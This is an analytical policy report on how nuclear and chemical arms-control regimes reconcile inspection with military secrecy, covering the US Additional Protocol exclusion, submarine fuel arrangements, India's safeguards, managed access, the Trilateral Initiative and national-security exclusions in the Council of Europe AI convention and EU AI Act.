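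The dispute is over who decides what to exclude from inspection. American officials argue that no outsider can review an exclusion without learning something about what it protects. That is a reason to limit what a reviewer sees, but not to rule out every check. For example, the United States could publish a yearly total of its exclusions, which would reveal very little about any single laboratory. The United Kingdom already publishes its withdrawals from safeguards and evidently considers the risk acceptable.

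The missing check matters more for the United States than for Russia, which promised much less. The United States takes credit for having the broadest protocol of the five, and other governments must trust that it uses the exclusion only for real secrets. They have no particular evidence of abuse, but they would be unlikely to have any if it occurred.

### Scarce inspectors

In the same negotiations, in October 1996, Russia argued that including the nuclear-weapon states was unrealistic because monitoring their vast number of nuclear facilities would cost the Agency a tremendous amount. Cost is also one reason the Agency selects few facilities in these states today.

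Cost is a better argument against inspecting every facility than against doing more. The other four states could report on every facility they offer, as the United Kingdom does, without any extra inspections. The five could also pay for inspections themselves. If full coverage doubled the Agency's 2020 verification spending, an equal split of the increase would cost each state about 30 million euros a year. The Agency would still have to recruit and train staff, which takes years, and the inspected states would also have to pay for escorts and security.

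It is less clear what the money would buy. Inspecting more American fuel factories would not reduce the burden on Japanese ones. It would only help them compete, by imposing similar costs on their rivals. If the concern is Japan's costs, the five could contribute more to the Agency's work there, or the Agency could inspect more of the French plants that supply Japan and so inspect the fuel less when it arrives. As a matter of fairness alone, unequal burdens are a legitimate but fairly small grievance that money could largely settle.

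### Gift or bargain?

The remaining defence is that the five do more than they have to. The NPT does not require the United States to open any facility. If it opens one anyway, other countries are no worse off than if it had opened none, so they cannot complain that it did not open two. The Non-Aligned states rely on a similar principle when they insist that voluntary confidence-building measures must not become legal obligations. They are consistent, since they ask the five to "undertake" full-scope safeguards without claiming that the five are already obliged to accept them.

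The defence fails because the five made their offers to get something in return. In 1967 the American and British offers helped to persuade West Germany and Japan to accept the NPT, and the bargaining over the Additional Protocol thirty years later was more explicit. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck reconstructed that bargaining from the committee's records in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (2010), written for the US Department of Energy.

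The Agency's first three drafts applied only to states with comprehensive agreements. When the committee met in July 1996, Egypt proposed that the preamble call for safeguards in a "universal and non-discriminatory manner". Spain argued that secret programmes could be discovered only in states with comprehensive agreements, and that inspectors would need help from other countries to find them. It concluded that every state with a safeguards agreement should accept the measures that suited its own commitments.

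In October the nuclear-weapon states and India, which had no comprehensive agreement, wanted the protocol's title to refer only to comprehensive agreements. Most other governments wanted a title that left the question open. Belgium proposed a compromise under which each nuclear-weapon state would identify the measures it could accept. Brazil objected that this let the five pick and choose, and China also opposed the compromise.

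By January 1997 most of the five nuclear-weapon states had decided to accept some of the measures. The committee's chairman said the five were discussing how to ensure "a certain degree of parallelism" between their commitments and everyone else's. Each would tell the Agency's Board which measures it would accept before the Board voted on the protocol. The United Kingdom then presented a text on behalf of all five and said they would go no further. The United States warned that attempts to improve the text would fail.

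Australia still tried to have each nuclear-weapon state consult the Agency when choosing its measures, so that the Agency could say which ones would be most useful. It also wanted the states to consider measures that would make inspections more efficient, as well as those that would help prevent proliferation. China and Russia opposed the consultations, and the chairman dropped them from the final text, which disappointed Japan. The reference to efficiency stayed in, despite China's objection.

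On 15 May 1997 each of the five nuclear-weapon states told the Board what it would accept, and the Board approved the model protocol. President Clinton wrote that the United States would apply every provision except where doing so involved "information or locations of direct national security significance". The exclusion the United States later negotiated is wider, since it covers locations and information merely associated with activities of direct national security significance. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that the Board could not have reached consensus without the five states' commitments. Japan and Germany had said in the committee that parallelism was very important to them.

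The five therefore owed the other governments at least what they had announced to the Board, since those governments had agreed to intrusive new inspections partly because of these announcements. The five did not owe full inspection, because the non-nuclear-weapon states approved the model knowing that the five would choose their own measures. Those states had a weak bargaining position, as the fate of Australia's consultation clause showed, but they were not deceived. If the United States used its exclusion so widely that inspectors could see almost nothing, Japan could fairly complain that it had not received what was promised.

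### Does example persuade?

American governments have often defended the voluntary offer and the protocol as a good example that encourages other states to accept inspection. The growth in the number of protocols seems at first to support them. In mid-2009, a few months after the American protocol took effect, about 86 non-nuclear-weapon states had protocols in force. By March 2026, according to the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, 144 states were implementing one, or about 138 without the five nuclear-weapon states and India.

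But the number rose faster before 2009. In the twelve years after the Board approved the model, about seven non-nuclear-weapon states a year brought a protocol into force. In the next seventeen years or so, about three a year did, though fewer states were left to join. If all 182 states that now have comprehensive agreements are counted as candidates from the start, about one in twenty of those still without a protocol brought one into force each year, both before and after mid-2009. The American protocol made no visible difference to that rate.

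The American example may still have influenced other governments, since the United States announced its intentions in 1997 and signed in 1998, long before 2009. Adoption might also have slowed more sharply if the United States had not ratified. But states had many other reasons to join. The European Union's non-nuclear members brought their protocols into force together in 2004. The Agency and friendly governments helped states with the legal work, and some suppliers preferred customers that had a protocol.

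Individual governments' decisions would be better evidence. A researcher could look for governments that said before 2009 that they were waiting for the United States and then ratified soon afterwards, or for ratification debates in which ministers cited the American protocol. If the American example works by reassuring industrial competitors, countries with large nuclear industries should have responded more strongly than countries with none. Brazil has such an industry, but it ties further non-proliferation commitments to nuclear disarmament, so it might well refuse a protocol even if inspectors visited every civil plant in the United States.

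The negotiations of 1996 and 1997 are the best evidence that the five states' conduct influenced others, but the influence came more through bargaining than through example. Japan and Germany wanted to know what the five would accept before consenting themselves. A state can ask for more while it is still bargaining, but once it has ratified its protocol it has less to bargain with, and the five have less reason to accept wider inspections themselves.

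### Preparing for a ban on weapons material

Some supporters of wider inspection argue that it would prepare the way for a treaty banning the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. Such a treaty would require inspectors at every enrichment and reprocessing plant in the five states, because those plants can make weapons material. Inspectors would do better to start early, because measuring equipment is easier to fit during construction than after years of operation, and a reprocessing plant's early records may be impossible to reconstruct.

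This is a sound reason for the Agency to select more plants of these kinds, especially in Russia and the United States, where it inspected only storage facilities in 2024. But inspectors would also need a way to find unlisted plants and to check that uranium for naval reactors did not end up in warheads, and practice at a commercial enrichment plant would not help with either task.

A lack of practice also does not explain why no treaty exists. Negotiations in the Conference on Disarmament, a standing forum in Geneva, have been stalled for decades. Rauf reports that the United States announced in 2024 that it would resume producing highly enriched uranium by 2030, and that China restarted plutonium separation in 2026. The 2026 Review Conference's first draft mentioned dismantling or converting production plants and moratoriums on producing weapons material, but the last draft mentioned neither.

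The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative asked for wider safeguards in the five nuclear-weapon states in 2013. Its recommendations for 2026 do not repeat the request. In the section on safeguards, the group urges states without a comprehensive agreement or an Additional Protocol to accept both, and asks nothing further of the five. Elsewhere, it wants the five to report at least twice in each review cycle, including on how much weapons material they have produced.

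The group has not necessarily changed its mind. It says its earlier papers have "enduring relevance", and it wants states to carry out past commitments in full, which would include Action 30. Chile, Nigeria, the Philippines and the United Arab Emirates also belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, which renewed its call for full-scope safeguards six weeks later. Still, in fourteen pages, the twelve governments make other requests but do not explicitly ask the five for wider inspection.

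### The 2026 Review Conference

The conference met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 and ended without an agreed document, as the conferences of 2015 and 2022 had. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the immediate obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on this sentence. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on Iran's safeguarded facilities. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw no consensus and did not put the draft forward for adoption.

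The wider dispute was over disarmament. According to Flatoff and Kimball, the five nuclear-weapon states disagreed about much else but worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. Rauf regards Iran as the immediate cause of the failure and the loss of those commitments as the deeper cause. This may understate Iran's importance, since the United States said it was ready to accept the final text, and many of the states unhappy with it might have accepted it too.

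None of these accounts lists inspection of the five among the disputes that sank the conference. The Non-Aligned states raised it on 4 May, but they also raised nuclear sharing, export restrictions and a Middle East zone free of nuclear weapons. Safeguards in general were not especially divisive at that stage. Most states welcomed the first draft's recognition of the Agency and its safeguards, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two*. The issue had been just as inconspicuous two years earlier. The safeguards section of the United Nations' *Chair's summary* (2024) runs to 24 paragraphs, and none of them records a call for wider inspection in the nuclear-weapon states. (Egypt complained at the time that such texts are rewritten under pressure from those states, though its complaint was mainly about disarmament.)

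If all five nuclear-weapon states had accepted full-scope safeguards in April, Iran and the United States would still have disagreed about the sentence on Iran, and the five would still have resisted commitments to disarm. The grievance about inspection probably contributed only as part of a broader resentment of double standards. Cuba expressed that resentment in 2024, when it protested that states with unfulfilled disarmament obligations were accusing a non-aligned country of neglecting its duties.

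The attacks on Iran made that resentment more concrete. The Agency's Board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and many delegations wanted the conference to say so. But Iran's declared plants had been open to inspectors under a compulsory agreement, while the United States, one of the two states that bombed them, chooses which of its own plants inspectors may see. Brazil warned the conference that treating safeguarded plants as legitimate targets would gravely weaken the logic of verification. A government deciding whether to accept more inspection may worry far more about attacks on its safeguarded plants than about how many American fuel factories the Agency visits.

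## Other ways to reconcile inspection with military secrets

Governments have found several other ways to keep military secrets from inspectors. Non-nuclear-weapon states may take submarine fuel out of ordinary safeguards. India decided for itself which of its plants were civil and which were military. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention must admit inspectors to military sites but may restrict what they see. In the 1990s, American, Russian and IAEA experts began designing instruments that would measure secret plutonium without showing anyone the measurements.

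### Fuel for submarines

Paragraph 14 of the model comprehensive agreement contains the exception for non-explosive military uses, such as powering a submarine. This paragraph became Article 14 of Australia's and South Korea's agreements.

The state must promise to keep the fuel out of weapons and assure the Agency that using it in a submarine does not break any earlier promise to use it only peacefully. The state and the Agency must then agree on when ordinary safeguards will stop and resume, and what the state will report in between. Ordinary safeguards apply again once the material returns to peaceful use.

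Critics call this a loophole because of how much material is involved and how long it stays out of sight. Suppose a submarine's reactor holds 250 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched fuel, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors would aim to detect the loss of one significant quantity from a civil store within a month, but submarine fuel may stay in the reactor for thirty years, and the submarine may be at sea for months at a time. Paragraph 14 requires the state to report the total quantity and composition of such fuel but does not expressly allow inspectors to check the figures. A state that wanted a bomb could therefore use a submarine programme as a reason to hold highly enriched uranium that inspectors do not measure. Any state with a comprehensive agreement can use the rule, including Iran, which told the Agency in 2018 that it intended to develop naval reactors.

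A state and the Agency can agree on more checks than paragraph 14 requires. Inspectors do not need to see a reactor's design to know whether anyone has removed its fuel. The American and British governments say that Australia will receive its fuel in complete, welded power units. To get at it, Australia would have to cut open the submarine in a dockyard and then process the fuel chemically in a plant it does not have. Inspectors could put seals on the reactor compartment before a voyage and examine them afterwards without learning how fast or how quiet the submarine is.

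An arrangement therefore has to settle questions such as at what point material leaves safeguards, what information the Agency receives and when routine inspection resumes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards* (2017) examines these questions. Canada considered buying nuclear submarines in the late 1980s but dropped the plan before it had an arrangement, and no state has completed one since.

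### Australia and Brazil in 2026

Australia plans to acquire eight nuclear-powered submarines under AUKUS, its 2021 pact with the United Kingdom and the United States. Its talks with the Agency on Article 14 were continuing in June 2026, according to the Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna's *Agenda item 11* (2026). The talks covered how to draw the material balance area and inspect the new facilities. Inspectors had already made complementary access visits and taken environmental samples at places connected with the programme.

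In the same statement, the three AUKUS governments promised that the Agency would be able to confirm, at every stage of the submarines' lives, that Australia had diverted no declared material, misused no declared facility and hidden no nuclear material or activities. This is far more than paragraph 14 requires, and if the final arrangement achieves it, the loophole will be small in Australia's case. But the governments have not published the measures that are supposed to achieve it.

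Brazil intends to build its submarine, reactor and fuel at home. Its safeguards agreement is with Argentina, the IAEA and ABACC, a joint Brazilian-Argentine inspectorate. Article 13 of that agreement provides for "special procedures" while nuclear material is in use for propulsion, as Brazil stressed in a 2022 working paper published by the United Nations. Paragraph 14 of the model agreement refers instead to not applying safeguards. Brazil's wording is stricter on paper because it assumes that some safeguards continue, but the real difference will depend on what the procedures contain.

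Brazil told the Agency in December 2021 that it wanted to begin discussing these procedures (IAEA, 2024). By May 2026 officials of both inspectorates had visited the relevant facilities, and Brazil said the procedures would protect "sensitive technological and operational information" while letting the Agency confirm that no material had been diverted. There is time to finish the procedures. *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short* (Petrov, 2026) reports that the first submarine is now due in 2038, thirteen years late, and that the navy says it needs another 194 million dollars a year.

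The two programmes carry different risks. Australia will hold fuel that is close to weapons grade but has no plant for enriching uranium or extracting it from fuel, so the main task there is to check that sealed reactors stay sealed. Brazil will use low-enriched uranium, which cannot make a bomb without further enrichment, but it has enrichment plants and will make the fuel itself. The risk in Brazil depends largely on when the special procedures begin. If they began when uranium left the enrichment plant, the Agency might lose track of it throughout fuel manufacture. Starting them only when the finished fuel entered the reactor would let inspectors measure the uranium until then.

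### Who approves a submarine arrangement

Governments also disagree about who may accept an arrangement on the Agency's behalf. Delaflora Cassol and Revill (2025) record "divergent views" on naval propulsion among NPT parties, and the dispute intensified when South Korea announced its own plans. In September 2026 South Korea formally notified the Agency that it wanted to start consultations under Article 14, according to Yonhap's *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026). The supplier of its fuel is still undecided.

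On 18 November China's ambassador told the Board that the Board and all member states should decide how to monitor South Korea's submarine fuel. The United States replied that the Agency already had the authority to negotiate, as Alaska Native News' *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* (2026) reports. In a March statement published by the Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna, the AUKUS governments had similarly said that the Agency could negotiate with each state directly and in confidence.

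China's argument has some merit, although China also has an obvious strategic interest in obstructing its neighbours' submarines. The first completed arrangement will influence every later one, so other governments have good reason to care about its terms. This supports publishing the general terms and having the Board debate them. It is a weaker argument for requiring all member states to consent, since any one of them could then block a use of nuclear material that the NPT permits. The AUKUS governments say the Director General will send Australia's finished arrangement to the Board "for appropriate action", which does not specify whether the Board will approve it or only take note of it.

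Whatever the Board's role, a state that uses paragraph 14 must get the Agency's agreement on procedures and say how much material is involved. The United States has to do neither when it uses its own national-security exclusion.

### India's line between civil and military

India never joined the NPT, and after its 1974 test many suppliers refused to sell it reactors and uranium. In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed on a way to reopen this trade. India would separate its civil facilities from its military ones and place the civil ones under safeguards. The Agency's Board approved the resulting agreement, INFCIRC/754, in August 2008. The main supplier countries lifted their restrictions a month later, and the agreement came into force in 2009.

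Under its 2006 separation plan, India itself decided which nuclear facilities were civil and therefore open to inspection. A facility counted as civil if India determined that it was not relevant to the country's "strategic programme", the official term for nuclear weapons work. India could also exclude a facility because of its location, so a laboratory that did no military work stayed closed to inspectors if it was inside a weapons research centre. India offered for inspection 14 of the 22 power reactors then operating or under construction. It kept its fast breeder reactors, which can produce plutonium very well suited to weapons, off the civil list.

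India, like the United States under its voluntary offer, decides for itself which facilities matter to national security and does not have to show inspectors the ones it excludes. The two agreements differ in how they treat a facility after the state has opened it to inspection. India's agreement is item-specific, so nothing it covers may serve a military purpose. Safeguards on a listed facility end only when India and the Agency jointly determine that it is no longer usable for relevant nuclear work.

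India's safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/754, gives firmer assurance about the facilities it covers than any of the five voluntary offers. The United States could lawfully move two tonnes of low-enriched uranium from a listed fuel factory to a weapons site by sending a notice. If the same batch were under safeguards in an Indian factory, moving it to a weapons site would break the agreement even if India gave notice, and inspectors who found it gone would have evidence of a violation.

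The agreement's weak point is its preamble, which states that India "may take corrective measures" to keep its civil reactors running if foreign fuel supplies stop. The agreement does not define these measures. Critics feared that India could cite the clause to withdraw reactors from safeguards, for instance if suppliers cut off its fuel in response to a nuclear test. The operative articles do not give India that right, so the Agency would have the better legal case, but India could still point to the preamble.

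A more serious objection is that inspecting civil plants may do nothing to limit military ones. Suppose India mines 400 tonnes of uranium a year and its power reactors need all of it. If it imports 300 tonnes for safeguarded reactors, it can send 300 tonnes of its own to unsafeguarded ones. The Agency would correctly report that all the imported uranium stayed in peaceful use, even though the imports had allowed India to make more plutonium for weapons. Supporters of the deal replied that India had enough domestic uranium for its weapons in any case, and that inspectors would see more of its industry than before.

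In 2024 the Agency applied safeguards at 16 facilities in India, compared with ten in the five nuclear-weapon states combined. India accepted inspection to obtain foreign uranium and reactors, because suppliers want to know where their goods are. The higher number therefore does not mean that India is more open about its weapons.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, allows no party to keep chemical weapons, and every party must accept inspection by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The United States, which once had one of the two largest stockpiles, destroyed the last of its declared chemical weapons in July 2023 while OPCW inspectors verified the destruction, but no nuclear-weapon state has eliminated its nuclear arsenal under the NPT.

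The Chemical Weapons Convention cannot exclude military sites, because an army would probably keep chemical weapons there. Under Article IX, any party that suspects a violation may request a "challenge inspection" of any facility or location in another party's territory, declared or not. The inspected state has no veto. Only the Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can stop the inspection, by a three-quarters majority of all its members within twelve hours, if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention.

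Managed access protects the state's other secrets. The rules for challenge inspections give the state the right to take measures "necessary to protect national security", but forbid it to use this right to conceal a violation. A state that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion another way.

Suppose another party suspects that an American missile factory is filling warheads with nerve agent. Staff may cover the guidance systems and take other protective measures much like those listed for the US Additional Protocol. If most of the factory's forty rooms hold secrets, the United States may ask the inspectors to enter only, say, eight. The inspectors choose which ones, so the factory's managers cannot steer them to harmless rooms. The United States may also restrict chemical analysis to testing for listed chemicals and their breakdown products,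 which can detect nerve agent without revealing the recipe for a secret rocket fuel.

If everyone follows these rules, the inspectors can judge fairly well whether the factory filled warheads without learning the missile's secrets. Filling warheads would probably leave traces in more than one room, and the factory's managers could not know in advance which rooms to clean. Finding eight of forty rooms clean still does not prove that the other thirty-two are clean.

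### The president's power to refuse

The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, which put the convention into effect in the United States, contains a different rule. Section 307 lets the president deny a request to inspect any American facility if the president determines that the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". The president does not have to offer managed access first or resolve the suspicion by other means. The word "may" makes the test easy to meet, since any visit by foreigners to a missile factory might pose some threat. Another provision forbids sending samples collected in the United States to laboratories abroad, although the convention lets the OPCW send samples to outside laboratories for confirmation.

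The convention obliges the United States to admit the inspectors to the missile factory under restrictions, but the act lets the president refuse them entry. The convention does not allow reservations to its articles, and under international law a state cannot excuse a breach of a treaty by citing its own legislation. The president's refusal would therefore be legal under American law but would still violate the convention.

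Legally, then, the United States still has the same obligations as Fiji, and a refusal would give other parties grounds for a complaint. Under the US Additional Protocol, by contrast, the Agency agreed to the national-security exclusion. A refusal under the 1998 act would also be visible, unlike an omission from a nuclear declaration, because someone must first have asked to inspect a particular place.

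In practice the equality is weaker, because few states could turn away an inspection team as safely as the United States could, and Congress announced in advance that the president might do so. Any government with something to hide can point to the American law and pass a similar one. Even if no president ever uses the power, and none is publicly known to have done so, its existence makes it harder for American diplomats to insist on access elsewhere.

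No party requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first twenty-five years, so managed access at a suspected military site remains largely untested under the convention. Governments may have held back because they expected a refusal, feared a retaliatory request or would have been embarrassed by a clean result. The procedure is still some deterrent even when unused.

### Measuring a secret

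Chemical inspectors can protect secrets by testing only for a list of banned substances, but protecting secrets is much harder with nuclear warheads because the inspected object is itself secret. In the 1990s the United States and Russia had more plutonium than they needed for weapons, much of it still in warhead components. The shape and mass of a component can reveal how the warhead works. An ordinary safeguards measurement would therefore give inspectors from non-nuclear-weapon states information that Article I of the NPT is meant to keep from their governments.

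The two countries and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative in 1996 to find a way round this. Shea and Rockwood write in *Nuclear Disarmament* that the three parties wanted a system in which the Agency could "accept and monitor" warheads or their components as a step towards disarmament under Article VI. Their solution was to check whether an object had certain agreed properties, or "attributes", without revealing the underlying data. *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, by the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, lists three attributes: the presence, isotopic composition and mass of plutonium.

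A closed container goes into a shielded chamber with two kinds of detector. One records gamma rays, whose energies show that plutonium is present and how much of it is plutonium-240, an isotope that is scarcer in weapons material than in ordinary reactor plutonium. The other counts neutrons that arrive in bursts, which come mostly from plutonium-240 splitting of its own accord. Together they give the total mass:

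total plutonium ≈ mass of plutonium-240 ÷ fraction of plutonium-240

If the neutron counter finds 240 grams of plutonium-240 and the gamma detector finds that plutonium-240 makes up 6 per cent of the plutonium, the container holds about 4 kilograms. In an ordinary inspection, these figures would appear on a screen. Here, a computer inside the shielding compares them with limits that both sides have agreed beforehand. The answer is yes if

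- plutonium is present,
- the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below, say, 0.1, and
- the total mass is above, say, 2 kilograms.

The only output from the enclosure is a green or red light for each attribute. The shielding, the restricted display and the rules for erasing data make up the "information barrier". If someone opens the enclosure during a measurement, the system shuts down and clears its memory.

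The limits must stay fixed, because inspectors who could reset them before each measurement could work out the mass. If they knew only that it was between 0 and 8 kilograms, they could first ask whether it was above 4 kilograms, then above 2 or 6 depending on the answer, and so on. Each answer would halve the range, so six answers would reveal the mass to within 125 grams. A yes-or-no display therefore protects a secret only if both sides also agree on how many questions inspectors may ask and which ones.

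A green light does not prove that the container holds part of a warhead, because a state could put in a plain lump of weapons-grade plutonium instead. This hardly matters if the aim is to reduce stocks, since the state would still have given up more than 2 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium, but it would matter for a treaty that counted dismantled warheads. The measurement also does not show how much plutonium the state has kept.

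### From demonstration to storage

After this first measurement, according to VCDNP, inspectors would seal and monitor the containers, follow them to a conversion plant and measure them again. Staff would turn the plutonium into an unclassified form inside a "black box", an area that inspectors could not enter, and the Agency would verify what came out. Shea's *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (2001) explains that placing this unclassified material under inspection, with an undertaking not to reuse it, serves a different purpose from inspecting material that is still classified.

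The technology made good progress. In August 2000 American scientists at Los Alamos showed Russian visitors an attribute system with an information barrier, using it to measure a real weapons component. Scientists kept developing the method after the Initiative ended, and in 2009 they demonstrated a prototype built for the Initiative that combined neutron counting and gamma-ray measurement behind a barrier. Rockwood, a lawyer who worked on the Initiative, notes that the parties also negotiated a model agreement between 1999 and 2001, and that states could still use it.

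One serious technical problem remained, which VCDNP calls instrument authentication. The host must be sure that the machine leaks nothing, and the inspectors must be sure that it is not rigged to show green. These needs conflict because a government will not let foreigners take apart a machine that has just measured a warhead component, nor will it allow measurements with equipment it has not examined itself. Inspectors can test the machine on unclassified plutonium of known mass. They can also choose one of several identical machines at random for the inspection and dismantle another. But a well-hidden alteration to a computer chip might escape these tests, and the host has more time and access than the inspectors.

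The work ended for political reasons before anyone solved this problem. The 2000 NPT Review Conference had called for the Initiative's completion, and the Agency's Board was looking forward to the new task. According to Shea, who headed the Agency's office for the Initiative, elections then changed the leadership in both countries, and the incoming governments "decided to end the effort, call it a success, and walk away". The Initiative ended in 2002 without the Agency having taken on any classified material.

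The Initiative shows that secrecy alone does not justify a complete exclusion, because a useful measurement was possible even when the secret was the design of a warhead. But the method depends heavily on the inspected state, which has to help build the machine, bring out the object and accept the result. A government that could exclude the object had little reason to go to this trouble unless it wanted others to believe that it was disarming.

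### Access to Iranian military sites

In May 2025, during talks with Iran, the United States asked for far more access than it gives inspectors itself. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told Fox News that Iran should open all its nuclear facilities and should not fear inspectors "of any kind, including Americans". He complained that under the 2015 nuclear deal "you could not inspect military sites", and said a country making nuclear weapons would probably make them there. NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group, published a transcript of his remarks in *Secretary Rubio says no enrichment*.

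Rubio was right about where a weapons programme might be but wrong about the deal, which contained no exemption for military sites. Inspectors could request access to an undeclared place, and if Iran objected, a procedure lasting up to 24 days would settle the matter. Iranian officials said publicly that they would keep inspectors out of military bases. But in September 2015 the head of the IAEA visited Parchin, a military complex where the Agency suspected past weapons research, and Iranian staff took environmental samples there while the Agency monitored them. Critics thought this arrangement too generous to Iran, but it was at least a form of managed access at a military site.

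The United States can defend asking Iran for more access than it gives inspectors itself, because of the two countries only Iran has promised not to make nuclear weapons. That promise justifies some access to Iranian military sites, but not unrestricted access, because Iran has missiles and air defences to hide. Whether the inspectors should include citizens of a hostile power is a separate question.

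The Arms Control Association's *The Trump Administration Must Prioritize Verification in Iran Talks* treats Iran's return to its comprehensive safeguards agreement as "non-negotiable", but would leave harder provisions, such as verifying the absence of certain weapons-related work, for later talks if necessary.

Since the attacks of June 2025, Iran has also had reason to fear that inspectors' information could help an air force find targets. In November 2026 Iran told the Agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening its nuclear facilities. It also complained about an American reward of up to 20 million dollars for information on its programme, and asked the Agency to keep what it learned confidential (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused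 Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). In the previous quarter, inspectors had visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

Iran is legally required to admit inspectors even if the threats continue, and it may be using the threats as an excuse. But managed access cannot remove the fear they create, because the inspector's report must give the building's location even when a cloth hides the centrifuge's design.

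The table orders the devices from those that shut inspectors out to those that let them verify something about the secret itself.

| Device | Who decides | What stays hidden | What assurance is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion in the US Additional Protocol | The United States alone | The activity, and usually the fact that it was excluded | None about the excluded activity |
| Refusal under the 1998 chemical weapons act | The US president | The whole facility | None about the facility, but other states know of the refusal and can call it a breach |
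| India's separation plan | India | All military facilities | Listed civil facilities and their material stay out of weapons |
| Paragraph 14 for submarine fuel | The state chooses the activity, and the Agency must agree to the procedures | The reactor's design and the submarine's movements | At least the reported amount of fuel and its later return to safeguards, and more if the arrangement provides for it |
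| Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention | The state, which must still try to resolve the suspicion | Equipment, papers and data unrelated to chemical weapons | Usually an answer to the inspectors' question |
| Information barrier | Both sides, when they design the instrument and set its limits | The object's shape, exact mass and composition | A yes or no on each agreed attribute, if both sides trust the instrument |

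## National-security exclusions in existing AI rules

For national security, a treaty or law can leave military activities outside its scope, or it can cover them but exempt them from inspection. The nuclear system does both. The NPT's ban on acquiring nuclear weapons does not apply to the United States, but it does apply to Australia, even to submarine fuel that has left ordinary safeguards. If Australia put that fuel into a bomb, it would violate the NPT, and a defector could expose the violation even though no inspector had been measuring the fuel.

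Excluding an activity from a rule's scope weakens the rule more than excluding it from inspection, because the activity then breaks no rule even if it is exposed. A defector who revealed a new American warhead, for example, would expose a secret but not a violation. A scope exclusion can also block inspection of activities that the rule still covers. If no outsider may check whether an activity is really military, officials can hide a civil activity by calling it military.

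The main international AI rules exclude national security and defence. None of them provides for inspections of military laboratories, so their drafters did not need a clause like the one in the US Additional Protocol.

### The Council of Europe convention

The first binding international treaty on AI is a framework convention on AI, human rights and democracy. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted it in May 2024 and opened it to countries outside Europe. The convention requires parties to ensure that AI used by public authorities, or by companies acting for them, is consistent with human rights and democracy. Parties must also address the risks from other private uses, but they can choose how.

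Article 3 contains separate exclusions for security and defence. Under Article 3(2), a party "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", on the understanding that these activities will comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions and processes. Article 3(4) places "matters relating to national defence" outside the convention, with no such understanding. A government may therefore choose to apply the convention to its intelligence service, but it has no such choice for its army's targeting software.

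"Related to" is a looser test than the "direct national security significance" in the American nuclear agreements. A system that screens visa applicants might well be related to national security, but its significance would often be indirect. According to the convention's explanatory report, the convention covers ordinary police work only where national security interests are not at stake.

The convention does not specify who decides whether an activity qualifies for the national-security exclusion, so in practice each party decides for itself. Another government could object at the conference of the parties, but the convention gives no court jurisdiction over the dispute. Each party must have an independent mechanism to oversee compliance, but a government could tell the overseers that the convention does not apply to the system they are asking about.

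Some people affected by such a system could still go to court under the European Convention on Human Rights, which has no general exclusion for national security. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights found that parts of Britain's bulk interception of communications violated the rights to privacy and free expression. The same court could review an AI surveillance system in Britain or Norway, but it has no jurisdiction over the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel or Uruguay, which have also signed the AI convention.

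The convention is not yet in force. Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* still listed 21 signatories in late October and only one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states. Once it has them, three months must pass, and it takes effect on the first day of the following month. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from member states. Even if all four arrived in December 2026, the convention would not take effect until April 2027.

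When it ratified the convention, the EU declared that it would apply the convention to private companies through its AI Act, which has a separate security exclusion.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act has been in force since August 2024, and its obligations take effect in stages. Under Article 2(3), the Act does not apply to areas outside EU law and does not affect the member states' powers over national security. The article also excludes AI systems to the extent that anyone places them on the market, puts them into service or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". It likewise excludes systems that are not placed on the market or put into service in the EU if their output is used there exclusively for those purposes. Both exclusions apply "regardless of the type of entity", so they cover private contractors as well as armies.

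If a company makes software that recognises faces in video and sells it only to defence ministries, the Act does not cover the software. If the company also sells it to police forces, it must comply with the Act, because law enforcement is not an excluded purpose. An intelligence agency may still use the same product for national security without that use coming under the Act. The Act's preamble explains most of this. It also provides that if a system built for an army later goes to the police, whoever puts it to the new use must make sure that it complies.

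A company judges for itself whether its only customers are defence ministries, and it does not have to apply for the exclusion or tell a regulator. A regulator that suspects a civil use can investigate. The company can challenge the regulator's decision in a national court, which can refer questions of EU law to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

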